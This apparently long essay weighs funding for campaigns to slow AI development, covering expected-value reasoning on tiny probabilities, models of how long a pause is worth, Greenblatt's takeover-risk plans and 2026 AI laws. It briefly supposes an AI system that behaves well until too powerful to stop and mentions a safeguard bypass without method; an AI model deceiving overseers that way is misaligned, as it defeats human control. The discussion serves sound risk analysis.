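*The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011) also uses cap and trade as one of its main examples. Supporters of cap and trade worked for more than a decade and had the help of a former vice president, an Oscar-winning film and large businesses, but the legislation never reached the Senate floor. Advocates of health care reform used similar methods over several decades and won in 2010. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck. The lobbying estimates fit that view reasonably well, since a bill with a 55% chance of passing fails almost half the time even if nobody makes a mistake.

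In "The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy" (2011), Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt conclude that funders should not try to grade single campaigns, because most advocacy fails, nobody knows in advance which strategy will work, and many groups claim credit when something passes. They recommend backing a wide range of organisations and strategies and judging all the grants together over the longest practical period. That period should extend beyond the passage of a law, because a later legislature can dismantle it. They would also judge organisations more than projects, by asking whether the staff can notice political changes and adapt to them, since a group that abandons its original plan at the right moment may be more useful than one that meets every target in it.

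A funder could use this advice to excuse almost any portfolio. One that has achieved nothing after ten years may need an opportunity that hasn't come yet, or it may be useless. If the projects all depended on the same opportunity and it never came, twenty failures are little more informative than one. In the example above, all twenty would fail at least 90% of the time even though every one of them was sound. The funder would learn more from what the groups did when a smaller opportunity appeared.

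Other writers have looked for more reliable methods than a funder's instinct. Levine's *how to evaluate advocacy* reports that Teles and Schmitt recommend, among other things, appraisal by other advocates. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing advocacy* describes a system that scores projects on nine conditions, including effective champions in government and favourable timing. Such scores can help a funder see that ten of her grants all depend on the same senator. They can also help her spot an overoptimistic forecast. If a campaign needed nine independent things to go right and each had a 90% chance, it would succeed only 39% of the time.

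### One in a hundred and one in a billion

The argument so far has assumed that expected value is a good guide however small the chance of success. Few people object to acting on a 1% chance. Households insure against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. Philosophers argue about much smaller chances, such as one in a billion, of enormous rewards.

The standard example is Pascal's mugging, which the philosopher Petra Kosonen describes in an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days of life in return. You are almost certain that he is lying. But if you give his story any chance of being true, he can promise a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Most people think something is wrong with this reasoning.

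Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that, for any guaranteed modest good and any probability above zero, however tiny, a large enough reward makes the tiny chance of it better than the guarantee. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts this view on the grounds that the alternatives are worse. It opens with a choice between a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria and speculative physics research with a minuscule chance of making astronomically many happy lives possible.

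He argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must turn down trades that look obviously good. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability decide between them. Their choices may depend on distant events that they can't affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt. They sometimes refuse to prefer a gamble even though they know they would prefer it whatever more they learned.

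The objection about good trades comes from *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2021), by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay that tries to answer the objection, describes the argument as a series of swaps. Suppose somebody is certain to save 1,000 lives. She can swap this for a 99% chance of saving a million. Each further swap multiplies the number of lives by a thousand and reduces her chance of saving them by 1% of its current value. Each swap seems to be an improvement, but after about 2,060 of them she has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving an unimaginable number of people, and will almost certainly save nobody.

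She can respond in three ways, all uncomfortable. She can accept every swap and be a fanatic. She can stop at some point, but then she must hold that no increase in the reward at that point could make up for a 1% reduction in her chance of getting it. Or she can say that every swap was an improvement but that she ends up no better off than she started, which means denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

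In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, because somebody who always maximises expected utility can end up poor and near death for the sake of rewards that never come. According to a summary of Kosonen's research, Monton calls the cutoff subjective within reason. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, because most people ignore that risk. His contemporary Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds.

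Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, looks for a middle position using stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Tarsney shows that if people are already very uncertain about how good the world will be, many gambles with higher expected value also dominate their alternatives. This supports ordinary expected-value reasoning about moderately small chances without requiring anyone to pay Pascal's mugger.

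### Small contributions that matter together

When many people can each add a small chance of success, ignoring those chances can mean losing a large combined one. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) examines the claim that individuals can ignore the risk of extinction because they are so unlikely to affect it. The paper's summary gives a counterexample in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and people can launch many cheap defences, each with a very small chance of working.

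Suppose each launch has a 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping the asteroid, and 100,000 people can make one launch each. Together they have a better than 99% chance of saving everybody. But someone who ignores all probabilities below Buffon's 1 in 10,000 won't launch, and if everyone follows that rule, the asteroid hits.

A campaign for restraint raises the same problem. On the hopeful estimate for Project A, the hypothetical project with a 2% chance of success, $10 million raises that chance by one in 1,000. If one person gives the money, the effect is ten times Buffon's threshold. If 10,000 people give $1,000 each, each gift adds about one in 10 million, and every donor could dismiss the effect of their own gift. The campaign has the same money and prospects either way, so it would be very odd if it were worth funding in the first case but not the second.

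Kosonen suggests that people should count the chance that their group will make a difference. A commenter on the summary objects that nobody chooses what the group does. If a donor controls only her own $1,000 and cares only about results, it isn't obvious why the effect of other people's money should count in favour of giving hers. This is a serious objection to Kosonen's proposal, but it doesn't justify the original rule, because the donor could instead stop rounding one in 10 million down to zero.

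Pruss (2022) proposes applying the discount to whole policies instead of single decisions, because someone who turns down a small chance of a huge benefit every day will, over a lifetime, have thrown away a good chance of it. This helps a foundation that makes hundreds of grants, since it can assess the whole programme. It helps an ordinary donor much less, because fifty annual gifts that each add a one in 10 million chance of success add up to only one in 200,000.

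### Wanting to have made the difference

People can accept expected value in principle and still dislike that their own work will probably achieve nothing. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that this dislike can conflict with wanting the world to be better. The paper distinguishes being cautious about how good the world will be from being cautious about how much good one does oneself.

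One of their examples uses a coin toss to stand for something the donor doesn't know about the world. With one set of numbers filled in, the goodness of the world comes out like this:

| Coin | No gift | Gift to Charity A | Gift to Charity B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 10 | 20 | 11 |
| Tails | 0 | 10 | 21 |

Suppose that, without a donation, the world will have a value of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Charity A adds 10 either way, while Charity B adds 1 on heads and 21 on tails. Donating to A therefore leaves the world at 20 or 10, and donating to B leaves it at 11 or 21. B's better outcome is higher than A's better outcome, and B's worse outcome is higher than A's worse outcome. Even someone very cautious about the state of the world should therefore choose B. A looks safe only to a donor who measures her own contribution and wants to be sure of having made a decent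 difference.

If many people are cautious in this way, they can defeat their own purpose. Suppose 10,000 donors can each save one life for certain or take an independent 1% chance of saving 200. They save 10,000 people if they all choose the certain option, and 20,000 on average if they all gamble. They will almost certainly save more than 10,000 by gambling, because about a hundred of the gambles will succeed. This depends on the gambles being independent. If they all relied on the same political opening, there would be a 99% chance that nobody was saved, and someone who cares only about the world could reasonably hesitate.

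Greaves and colleagues stop short of calling the desire to make a difference immoral, and they consider whether it might be a way of seeking meaning in one's life. But it is a poor reason for someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI to prefer a safe-looking project.

### How small is one donor's effect on AI restraint?

If the hopeful figures for Project A are anywhere near right, a large funder's chance of averting a catastrophe is low but not tiny. An expected gain of 0.03 percentage points gives her $10 million about a 1 in 3,300 chance of doing so. A $1,000 gift has about a 1 in 33 million chance, similar to the odds that one vote decides a presidential election.

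Those figures are invented, and more cautious ones are much smaller. In her argument about AI safety spending in general, Kosonen assumes a 0.1% risk of extinction from AI in the next century and supposes that $1 billion would reduce that risk by a hundredth. On her assumptions, $10,000 lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 billion, which is far below every threshold mentioned above. The full $1 billion would lower it by 1 in 100,000, which is above Condorcet's threshold.

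Even for a single contribution, the dispute about whether to ignore tiny probabilities rarely helps anyone choose between restraint and technical safety work. A researcher's next month or a donor's next $1,000 has only a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe either way, so a rule against acting on such chances will usually exclude both. The dispute matters more to a small donor choosing between work on AI risk and something like malaria nets, which she can be fairly confident will help somebody.

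Her answer doesn't have to depend on astronomical numbers of future people. With eight billion people alive today, Kosonen's cautious figure implies that $10,000 would save 0.8 lives in expectation, against 2.5 if the money goes to the Against Malaria Foundation. In the summary, however, the median expert puts the risk at 5%, not 0.1%. If $1 billion would still remove a hundredth of the risk, the same $10,000 would save 40 lives in expectation, counting only people who already exist. The chance that the gift averts extinction would still be only 1 in 200 million. A donor who accepts the experts' figure therefore needs to be willing to act on very small chances, but not to believe in enormous rewards like those the mugger offers.

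## How much risk would a slowdown remove if it happened?

Project A, the hypothetical long shot, would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 30 percentage points if it succeeded, and the published case for pausing until 2100 was based on an assumed gain of 20 points. A better estimate has to start from how dangerous AI would be without a delay, how fast safety research would reduce that danger during a delay, and what people would lose by waiting.

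### When another year is worth the wait

Carlsmith considers an idealised case in which every developer stops, nobody cheats, and development can restart whenever people choose. Even then, delay leaves people dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured, and exposed to engineered pandemics and nuclear wars that it might have helped prevent. So another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers misalignment risk by more than the background risk that safe superintelligence would have removed in that year.

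Carlsmith uses a background death rate of 0.75% a year, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die annually. For existential catastrophes unrelated to AI, he uses 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both dangers, misalignment risk would only have to fall by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year to justify waiting. Carlsmith thinks this is quite easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades.

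Suppose, for illustration, that misalignment risk starts at 20% and each year of safety research removes 15% of whatever risk remains. The risk falls by 3 percentage points in the first year, 0.82 in the ninth and 0.69 in the tenth. Someone who weighs this reduction against the 0.75% of people who die each year should therefore stop waiting after nine years, when the remaining risk is 4.6%. Someone who counts only existential catastrophes, and puts the risk of one during the wait at 0.1% a year, should wait 21 years, until misalignment risk is about 0.7%.

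The answer changes a good deal with the pace of safety research. All the rows below start from a 20% risk.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Fall in the first year | Years worth waiting, at 0.1% background risk | Years worth waiting, at 0.75% | Risk removed by a three-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 pp | 0 | 0 | 0 pp |
| 5% | 1 pp | 45 | 6 | 2.9 pp |
| 15% | 3 pp | 21 | 9 | 7.7 pp |
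| 50% | 10 pp | 7 | 4 | 17.5 pp |

If research achieves nothing, delay is pointless however high the risk is. If research goes very fast, a short delay is enough.

The last column matters most for judging a campaign, since few people expect a pause to last 21 years. With 15% progress, a three-year pause removes 7.7 points of misalignment risk and adds about 0.3 points of other existential risk, for a net reduction of about 7.4 points. That is more than Project B's 5 points but far less than Project A's 30, which would be impossible when the risk is only 20%.

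Delay is worth much less when the starting risk is low. If the risk is 1% and research removes 15% of it a year, the first year of delay lowers the risk by only 0.15 percentage points. It is then worth delaying for about three years at the 0.1% rate, and not at all at the 0.75% rate. Carlsmith makes this kind of point against advocates who would restrain AI even at a risk of 1% or less, without asking how quickly the risk is falling, and against those who would lift a pause only after a formal proof of safety.

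The test leaves out a lot. Nobody knows the starting risk or how fast it would fall, and the risk might fall in jumps. The background rates could also change. Existing AI tools might make the world safer during a pause, or they might help more people build biological weapons. Carlsmith's biggest doubt about long delays is that other existential risks could rise in this way. On the other hand, if the years after a safe superintelligence arrives might still be dangerous, then waiting for it does less harm than the test assumes. The test also ignores how much better life might become, and every effect of a pause other than the delay.

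Carlsmith concludes that a well-coordinated world would hold back superintelligence for at least a few years, and potentially quite a bit longer. He admits that it is odd to imagine a civilisation that coordinates perfectly on AI but still faces today's level of risk from pandemics and nuclear war.

### If only people alive today count

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) is less willing to wait. He considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, because everyone alive today will die without some medical revolution.

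In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, and a failed one would kill everybody immediately. If the only choice is now or never, launching gives more expected years of life whenever

(1 − risk of failure) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

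Of course, now or never isn't the real choice. Bostrom therefore adds safety progress and works out the delay that maximises expected years of life:

best delay = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of failure if people launched today and r is the continuous rate at which that risk falls (about 0.163 if it falls by 15% a year). The annual death rate is m₀ before superintelligence, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, and m₁ after it, which he sets at 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these:

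| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Delays of more than ten years appear only where the starting risk is very high and safety research is fairly slow.

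Bostrom then varies the assumptions, but none of the following changes lengthens the best delay to decades. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is eight months. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the best delay rises to 2.6 years, because centuries of extra life are worth less to them now. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, they should launch immediately. If, in addition, each extra year matters less to somebody who already expects a very long life, the best delay is 1.1 years.

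With all three of those adjustments, and a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after 8.4 years, when there is still a 21% chance that everybody dies. Waiting longer would lower the risk further, but each person who dies before the launch loses about 1,400 years of life.

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% of living people each year, is too high by enough to matter, although he says he hasn't fully traced the source of the difference. Bostrom's own paper supports him, since it puts deaths at 170,000 a day. That is about 62 million a year, or a little under 0.8% of the world's population. A constant rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year.

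Bostrom chose a 2.5% annual death rate because, if held constant, it gives people an average of 40 more years of life. But real death rates aren't constant. Most people alive today are young enough that they will very likely survive the next ten years, so the 2.5% rate badly overstates how many people would die because of a short delay.

The best delay depends heavily on the assumed death rate. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 15% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of 2.7 years at an annual death rate of 2.5%, and just under ten years at 0.75%. The true rate would rise gradually as today's population aged, but even at 1% the formula gives about eight years. A lower death rate would also lengthen many of the short delays in the table, without any change in whose interests count.

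The other objection is that the model leaves out future people, which Carlsmith calls "a morally glaring omission" when the whole future of humanity is at stake. He also doubts that the model describes what living people want. If it did, they should be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, and hardly anyone is. Some people reply to Bostrom that anyone worried about dying before the launch could have their body frozen in the hope of revival, which would make delay less harmful. Carlsmith doesn't think this helps much, because even a 50% chance of revival would at most halve the harm, and he thinks the real chance is well below that.

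Bostrom says in the note introducing the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, dropped it because of length, and might never write it. He also says that the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

An older model, from Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), takes humanity's point of view. It weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the other existential risks that build up while people wait. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. Carlsmith's test gives a similar result if safety research is slow. If each year of research removes only 2% of the remaining misalignment risk, and other existential risks are 0.1% a year, waiting stops reducing total risk once misalignment risk is down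 to 5%. Binder adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept greater risks than humanity as a whole.

Counting future people therefore makes a longer delay worthwhile, but it doesn't justify waiting for certainty.

### Risk against growth

Economists approach the same choice through consumption. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that advanced AI could raise consumption per person by 10% a year at the price of a small annual chance of human extinction, and asks how long people should keep using it. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, finds that they should stop once consumption reaches the level c* at which

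v(c*) = g ÷ δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the annual chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and get less out of extra spending.

If δ is 2%, g ÷ δ is 5. That is already below 6, so people should not use the AI at all. If δ is 1%, g ÷ δ is 10, and the answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

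- If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, people should run the AI for 40 years. They end up 55 times richer if they survive, but there is a one in three chance that they don't.
- If extra consumption loses value faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, in economists' terms), they should run it for 4.5 years. They become 57% richer and accept a 4% chance of extinction.

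Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures to show how the trade-off works. But with a coefficient of 2 or more, there is a limit to how good wealth can make a person's life, so even infinite consumption doesn't justify a large gamble.

Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and they are in the same units as the lives at risk. Jones finds that if AI greatly reduces mortality, people can rationally accept large existential risks. Much of the gap between his results favoring caution and Bostrom's favoring speed therefore depends on whether superintelligence would make people richer or let them live for centuries. Someone who expects only the wealth should want considerable restraint, even if she cares only about herself.

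In Jones's basic model, stopping gives up growth and produces no safety research. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds growth from sources other than AI and safety progress during a pause. Houlden corrected the results in August 2025 because the original code could settle on a delay that was better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not the best overall. The new code finds cases in which some pause is better than none.

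Jones has also asked how much people should pay to make AI safer, assuming that somebody will build it. In Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is what a person's remaining years are worth, about 180 years of consumption in the United States. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

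Jones's main calculation assumes a one-off 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years. It also assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that a sum equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or 8.3% if the risk is half as large. Across simulations that vary the inputs over wide ranges, the average best level is above 8%. None of these figures includes the value of future generations. However, nobody has measured how much risk a given sum would remove, and Jones finds that spending may not be worth it if the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

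His valuation can also be used to estimate roughly what a slowdown is worth. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). A slowdown that removed one percentage point of misalignment risk would therefore be worth more than a year's output to the Americans alive today, if it delayed only economic growth. It might not be worth that much if it also delayed gains of centuries in lifespan.

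In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley use similar reasoning to argue more broadly that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They think an argument that depends on vast numbers of future people goes too far, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, which democratic governments can't demand. Campaigners can therefore make a decent case, at least for delays of a few years, to voters who care mainly about themselves and their families.

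The interests of living people justify enormous spending on safety but only short delays, because a pause, unlike spending, makes people wait for the benefits of AI.

### Ten years, or a few months

Carlsmith, Bostrom and Jones all describe what a perfectly coordinated world should do. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asks how things would go with different amounts of political will. He describes five situations, the last of which he calls Plan E.

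| Plan | Political will | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years, with slow and controlled development |
| B | The US government secures a lead and uses it for safety | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company spends its own lead on safety | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company has little support and limited computing power | Less than under Plan C |
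| E | Hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort | Almost none |

Under Plans C and D, developers would aim to hand safety work over to AI systems quickly, with much less assurance that those systems are trustworthy. Under Plan E, the main task is to create more political will.

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. Because the difference is 68 percentage points, a campaign that moves one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.68 points. To match Project B's gain of 0.01 points, a $10 million campaign would have to move about 0.015 points of probability, or one chance in 6,800.

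These numbers are one researcher's judgements, and a campaign is unlikely to turn Plan E into Plan A in a single step. A world that narrowly misses an international agreement might well have a cautious American government or a cautious leading company. Moving from such a world to Plan A would remove less risk, because it is already safer than Plan E. Greenblatt concludes that people should concentrate on improving how Plans C and D would go, and he stresses the role of AI companies' staff and leaders.

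The plans also differ in more than time. A world with strong international cooperation would probably spend more on safety and act on warnings sooner. If the ten years alone explained the difference between 75% and 7%, safety research would have to remove about 21% of the remaining risk every year. That is possible, but it is faster than the 15% in the illustration above, and there are reasons to expect the later years to achieve less than the early ones.

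### A month now or a month later

The analysis so far has assumed that a month of delay is worth about the same whenever it comes. Bostrom argues that a month is likely to do much more good late in development, once developers have a system capable enough to be dangerous but before they deploy it widely. Until that system exists, safety researchers must work on weaker ones and guess which findings will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly, look for ways it fails under controlled conditions, and use its abilities to speed up their work.

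He expects these gains to run out as researchers solve the easier problems. His more detailed model assumes that safety research removes risk at the following rates:

- 5% or 10% a year before the system exists;
- 70% a year for the first three and a half months after it exists;
- 25% a year for the next year;
- 5% or 10% a year for five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

If the risk falls by 5% a year before the system exists, one month of delay in that period removes about 0.4% of the remaining risk. At 70% a year, one month removes 9.5%, more than twenty times as much. The first 16 months of delay after the system exists cut the risk roughly in half. Bostrom assumed these rates and nobody has measured them, but his reasoning is sensible.

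The best pause in Bostrom's model is usually short. Suppose the system is five years away and safety research removes 5% of the risk in each of those years. The best pause after the system exists is then about nine months if the risk today is 20%, and about 16 months if it is 50%. When Bostrom also lets people choose the speed of the earlier stage, they often do best to get through it faster and pause at the end, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". That advice depends partly on the high death rate he assumes, which makes a slow early stage look more harmful, and on the assumption that people can stop when the time comes.

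Bostrom's rates also imply that a company acting alone could remove a surprising amount of risk. If the leading developer spent nine months of its lead on safety, as at the upper end of Greenblatt's Plan C, it would remove about 39% of the remaining risk. A ten-year pause, with 5% progress in the middle years, would remove about 62%. That would take a 75% risk down to 28%, not to Greenblatt's 7%. A long international halt is worth far more than a short one only if safety research stays productive for years after the easy problems are solved.

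A late pause has drawbacks. The period just before superintelligence may be an especially dangerous time to pause if AI is already helping people make weapons, which Carlsmith mentions as one argument for pausing earlier. Several developers may also be equally advanced by then, so none could pause alone without falling behind. Bostrom says that whoever is ahead now has a lead of only a few months.

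However, the best time to pause and the best time to work on a pause are different. A government can't stop a training run next month without a law that allows it to and inspectors who would notice the run. Carlsmith describes the early work as "building the brakes", so that people can slow down if they get stronger evidence that they need to. Someone who thinks a pause today would be a waste of time can still think now is a good time to draft the law.

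Bostrom's calculations on safety testing give some idea of what that option is worth. He compares people who must choose a launch date in advance with people who can wait for test results. If the system is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk each year, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another case, testing cuts the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the average risk at launch, but people are still better off because they stop waiting when the system looks safe. Both results depend on decision-makers acting on bad test results.

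### What people would do with the time

How quickly risk falls during a pause depends on how people use the time. Carlsmith would prefer to use it for alignment research done mostly by AI systems, because human researchers working alone might need a very long time if the problem is hard. But such a pause must still allow people to run models that are capable enough to be useful, with enough computing power, and those models must be safe enough to trust with the work.

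Human enhancement would take longer. Yudkowsky and Soares favour it because they think the alignment problem is too hard even for today's geniuses. Carlsmith expects any approach based on changing biological brains to need more than a decade, because somebody has to develop the methods, produce the enhanced people, and then wait for them to do the research at the speed of a human brain. He adds that people with enhanced abilities might seek power too.

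Whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer) would avoid some of that delay, since the copies could work fast and in large numbers. Carlsmith thinks the technology is still quite far off. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, so a large increase in effort could make a big difference, and advanced AI could speed it up further. He still expects it to take longer than building good automated alignment researchers, because brain research depends on slow physical experiments.

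Year-by-year tests undervalue projects whose benefits come late. Suppose that misalignment risk is 50%, and that a programme of human enhancement achieves nothing for twelve years and then cuts the risk to 10%. A pause to allow for this programme would fail Carlsmith's test in each of the first eleven years, even though the whole programme removes 40 percentage points of risk. During the wait, the world would face about 1.2 points of other existential risk, and about 9% of living people would die before the launch. The programme is worth doing by either measure if the pause lasts for twelve years, but it achieves nothing if the pause collapses after eight. Carlsmith favours automated research in large part because he doubts that a pause could last for decades.

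Governments and other institutions could also use the time to prepare for problems besides misalignment, or to strengthen the restraint so that it lasts longer. Some people would like humanity to improve its collective decision-making before deciding whether to build superintelligence at all. Carlsmith thinks that never building it would be a serious mistake, and that this won't really be an option, because restraint will be too leaky to last forever. These uses of the time might do a lot of good, but unless they speed up safety research, they do little to lower misalignment risk directly.

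The length of a pause is a poor guide to its value. Suppose that human researchers working alone would remove 5% of the remaining risk each year, and that help from AI systems would raise this to 15%. Starting from a 20% risk, a one-year pause that kept those systems running would remove 3 percentage points, while a three-year pause that switched them off would remove about 2.9.

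## How likely is binding restraint within one country, and what has effort changed so far?

Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about national law, but less so than about international agreement, partly because a government already has the power to make competing companies within its country pause together. He thinks it "decently likely" that governments will adopt AI regulation with real force as AI changes more of people's lives, and that some of it will target loss of control, but he leaves open whether it will be strong enough to work.

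Governments already require a company to convince a regulator before it flies a new airliner, sells a new medicine or runs a nuclear reactor. Carlsmith would ask the same of an AI developer before each potentially dangerous step. The developer would submit a safety case, a documented argument that the step is safe, to a neutral body that has to approve it. The body would see the developer's secrets, but rival companies could keep competing without sharing anything with each other. The regulator wouldn't need any AI of its own, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. A national regulator could therefore approve or block each step without gaining control of the most powerful systems.

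Enforcement is also easier within one country. Frontier training needs large data centres, which are hard to hide. Research on new training methods is harder to police because it needs much less equipment. But governments already ban some kinds of research, including work on chemical and biological weapons. Carlsmith expects a serious domestic ban to be a strong deterrent, even though the rewards for breaking it would be larger than for breaking existing research bans.

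These precedents show that a government could restrain developers if it wanted to, but they also suggest that it may not want to until serious harm has occurred. Congress began considering a stronger drug safety law in 1933 and passed one only in 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed about a hundred people. But the reformers already had a bill ready when the deaths occurred.

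### What the rules so far can stop

American laws on frontier AI mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with fines for those that don't. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 take a similar approach. California's SB 813 and AB 1405, both from 2026, deal with outside verification and auditors. Officials may be able to fine a company that broke the rules, but none of these laws lets them stop a training run, even if a report is alarming.

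California came closer in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to have a shutdown capability in place before training began. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, then wrote SB 53, which has no such requirement.

The EU AI Act is stronger at regulating the sale of models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the providers of general-purpose models and to make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer could lose the European market as a result, but the Act wouldn't prevent it from training its next model in Texas or using that model internally there.

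The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker than any of these. President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court.

The most forceful American intervention so far used export controls rather than an AI law. In June 2026 the administration imposed them on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei had refused a request to withdraw the models voluntarily, arguing that the flaw was too narrow to justify it. Once the controls applied, Anthropic removed public access everywhere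 because it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones in real time. The administration at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get round the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. It lifted the last of the controls on 30 June.

So even an American government that is generally hostile to regulation can take a leading model off the market within days. But the episode affected access to finished models. And because there was no standard written in advance, nobody knew what the company had to prove to get approval, and the requirement changed during the negotiation.

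Several bills would go further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding. The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

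The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks.

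| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it allows | Can it halt a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Law | Disclosure, incident reports, audits, fines | No |
| EU AI Act | Law, with enforcement since August 2026 | Fines; restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nothing enforceable | No |
| US export controls | Used in June 2026 | Cutting off foreign access to a model | Nobody has used them that way |
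| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Suspending development, release or internal use | Yes, if catastrophe is imminent |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Ordering a shutdown | Perhaps, after an incident |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Bill | Pausing advanced development until an agency exists | Yes |

None of the AI laws in the table can halt a training run, then, and the bills that could are still bills.

Even the FRONTIER Act would give the government only a narrow power. The government would have to show that a model is dangerous, and defend that finding at a hearing if the company asked for one, whereas an aircraft maker has to show that its plane is safe. A year's halt would take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, so it could rule out some improvised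 measures like those of June. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, asked for tools that the government could use before a catastrophe is imminent. The lack of such tools is a serious problem if the danger comes from a system that behaves well until it is too powerful to stop.

### What made companies pause

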